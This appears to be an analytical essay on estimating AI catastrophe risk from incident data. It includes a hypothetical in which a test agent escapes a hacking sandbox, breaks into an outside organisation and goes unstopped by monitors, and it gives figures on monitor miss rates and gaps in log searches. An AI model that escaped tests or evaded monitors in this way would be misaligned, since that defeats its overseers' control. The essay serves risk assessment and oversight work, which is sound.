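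California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and what would lead them to update their safety frameworks. Developers can choose those criteria themselves. Because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, a company that updated its framework only after such an incident might never have to update it.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets rules for the contents of Risk Reports and for outside review of them, but it gives hacking no threshold or rating of its own. The security blog's post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes this as odd, because hacking incidents changed the August assessment more than anything else did. The assessors had to fit those incidents into a chapter about misalignment, under a list of routes that did not describe them.

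Before its models can automate most AI research, Anthropic also intends to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. This may matter more to assessors than a promise to respond to incidents, because a company can respond only to incidents it finds, and an empty record is more informative if someone has searched for them.

thezvi would like companies to make "if-then" commitments, which state in advance what they will do if they observe a particular thing. This would suit incident data well. If Anthropic had written in February that an unnoticed break-in would raise its rating by one step, there would have been much less to argue about in August.

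### A scenario worked through

A hypothetical developer runs 100,000 hacking tests a year. In the scenario, an agent escapes from one of these tests, breaks into an outside organisation and shuts down an essential service, such as a hospital's computer systems. All the numbers here are invented except the UK institute's result.

| Step | Estimate | Could be wrong by a factor of | Where the estimate comes from |
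|---|---|---|---|
| Someone leaves the test open to the internet | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | Incident data, from searches of old logs |
| The agent attacks a real organisation | 1 in 5 | 2 | Incident data, from the UK institute's nine runs in 43 |
| Monitors and staff fail to stop it | 1 in 10 | 2 | Tests, in which they missed 4 of 40 simulated attacks |
| The organisation's own defences fail | 1 in 4 | 2 | Mostly tests, with a few incidents |
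| The break-in shuts down an essential service | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Expert judgement |

Multiplying the five estimates together, and then by 100,000 tests, gives 0.0005 disasters a year, or one every 2,000 years. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which could make the result too low, as with precursor analysis.

A factor of 3 in the table means that the assessor is 90% sure the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. If every step were wrong by its full factor in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 240. That is very unlikely if the errors are independent, since some will be too high and others too low. If each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor for the total is:

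**K = e<sup>√[(ln k<sub>1</sub>)² + (ln k<sub>2</sub>)² + …]</sup>**

Here each k is the factor for one step. The combined factor is about 17, so the 90% range runs from 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 120 a year.

Now someone searching old logs finds a real break-in that the monitors missed. Adding it to the test results would give 5 misses in 41 attacks, or 12%, which barely changes the total. But the missed case also suggests that simulated attacks may not resemble real ones, so staff search the logs for every real attempt that the monitors had a chance to catch. They find ten, including the first, and the monitors missed five. The assessor replaces 1 in 10 with 1 in 2 and keeps the factor of 2 because ten cases are not many.

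| | Best estimate per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new incident | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 120 |
| With the incident added to the tests | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 98 |
| After the search for all real attempts | 1 in 400 | 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 24 |

The search changed the risk estimate far more than the incident that prompted it. But attempts that set off an alarm are easier to find afterwards than attempts that didn't, so staff may have overlooked some that the monitors missed. If so, the monitors catch fewer than 1 in 2 attempts. The original incident is also evidence about the first step, since somebody must have left that test open, so a full update would revise both steps.

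The estimate has risen fivefold, but its range is still a factor of 17 in each direction. Most of that width comes from the last step, for which there is no incident data. Knowing the monitors' failure rate exactly would only reduce the factor to 15. If experts could estimate the last step to within a factor of 3, the factor would fall to 7. A developer that wants a more precise total should spend its money on studying what a break-in could do to a hospital, even though it has far more data about its monitors.

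### Are such numbers good enough for policy?

The first range in the table includes both a risk of 1 in 34,000 a year, which a government might accept, and one of 1 in 120, which it might refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that estimates of AI catastrophe have no sound basis seems to apply with full force to the step that rests on expert judgement, and if that step is a guess, so is the total. thezvi, who worries about AI far more than they do, has a similar complaint about Anthropic's formula, which is true by definition but very hard to fill in.

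This is a valid criticism of the total. A regulator should not ban or permit anything merely because a calculation like this one gives 1 in 2,000.

The comparisons are much more reliable. The wider search raised the estimated risk fivefold whether the chance of shutting down a hospital is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, because the same guess appears in both totals and cancels out. A developer can therefore learn that its monitors need urgent attention, and compare the benefit of better monitors with that of better-sealed tests, without knowing how likely a disaster is.

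An assessor who declines to give a number is still guessing, because a rating of "very low" or a decision to do nothing also rests on an opinion about the same unknown step. Writing the number down at least lets other people dispute it.

A government's decision should depend on how much annual risk it will tolerate. If its limit is 1 in 10, every range in the table is acceptable. If its limit is 1 in 1,000, that limit falls inside all three ranges, so the estimate cannot show whether the risk is acceptable. The government then has to give more weight to how burdensome each precaution is. Checking that a test is sealed before running it takes little effort and is worth doing anywhere in these ranges. Giving up hacking tests altogether would also mean losing the information they provide, and would need a better justification than this calculation.

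### What to state beside "no incidents"

From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rate Anthropic's models had some 133 million exchanges with them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the filters would have flagged. A search for flagged exchanges from these contractors during that period would therefore have found nothing, whatever they had asked.

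When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used another model to review the exchanges it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 exchanges, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse. It still retroactively raised its February rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

Outsiders can seldom discover a gap like this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can check the reasoning, but they depend on what the company has written down to know how hard anyone looked.

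An assessor who writes "no incidents" should therefore also state at least five things. The right-hand column gives them for Anthropic's September 2026 search, which found no cases beyond the four the company already knew about.

| What to state | Anthropic's September search |
|---|---|
| Definition: what would have counted | An event at least as severe as the four known break-ins |
| Exposure: how much use could have produced one | Some part of 481 million transcripts, since a model without internet access could not have reached an outsider |
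| Search effort: who looked, where and how | Software scanned every transcript for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged |
| Estimated detection probability | At least 47%, with 95% confidence, if the four known cases are typical |
| Changes since: what is different now | Newer models, stricter isolation of tests, and monitors that can stop a run |

The 47% figure is a lower bound on the share of incidents the search catches. The search found all four known cases, and it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so if it caught under 47% of incidents (0.47<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.05). The figure may be too high because the search's designers already knew about those four cases.

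A developer could better estimate the share of incidents its searchers find by planting realistic fake ones in its logs, without telling the searchers which are fake, and counting how many they find. Some of the fakes should leave no web address or other obvious clue. If the assessor has no basis for an estimate, they should enter "unknown". Readers should then treat "no incidents" as a description of the company's files and draw no conclusion from it about the model.

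The entry for changes needs revising most often. The assessor should give the date the search ended and name the model versions it covered, so that readers can see how much of today's use it leaves out.
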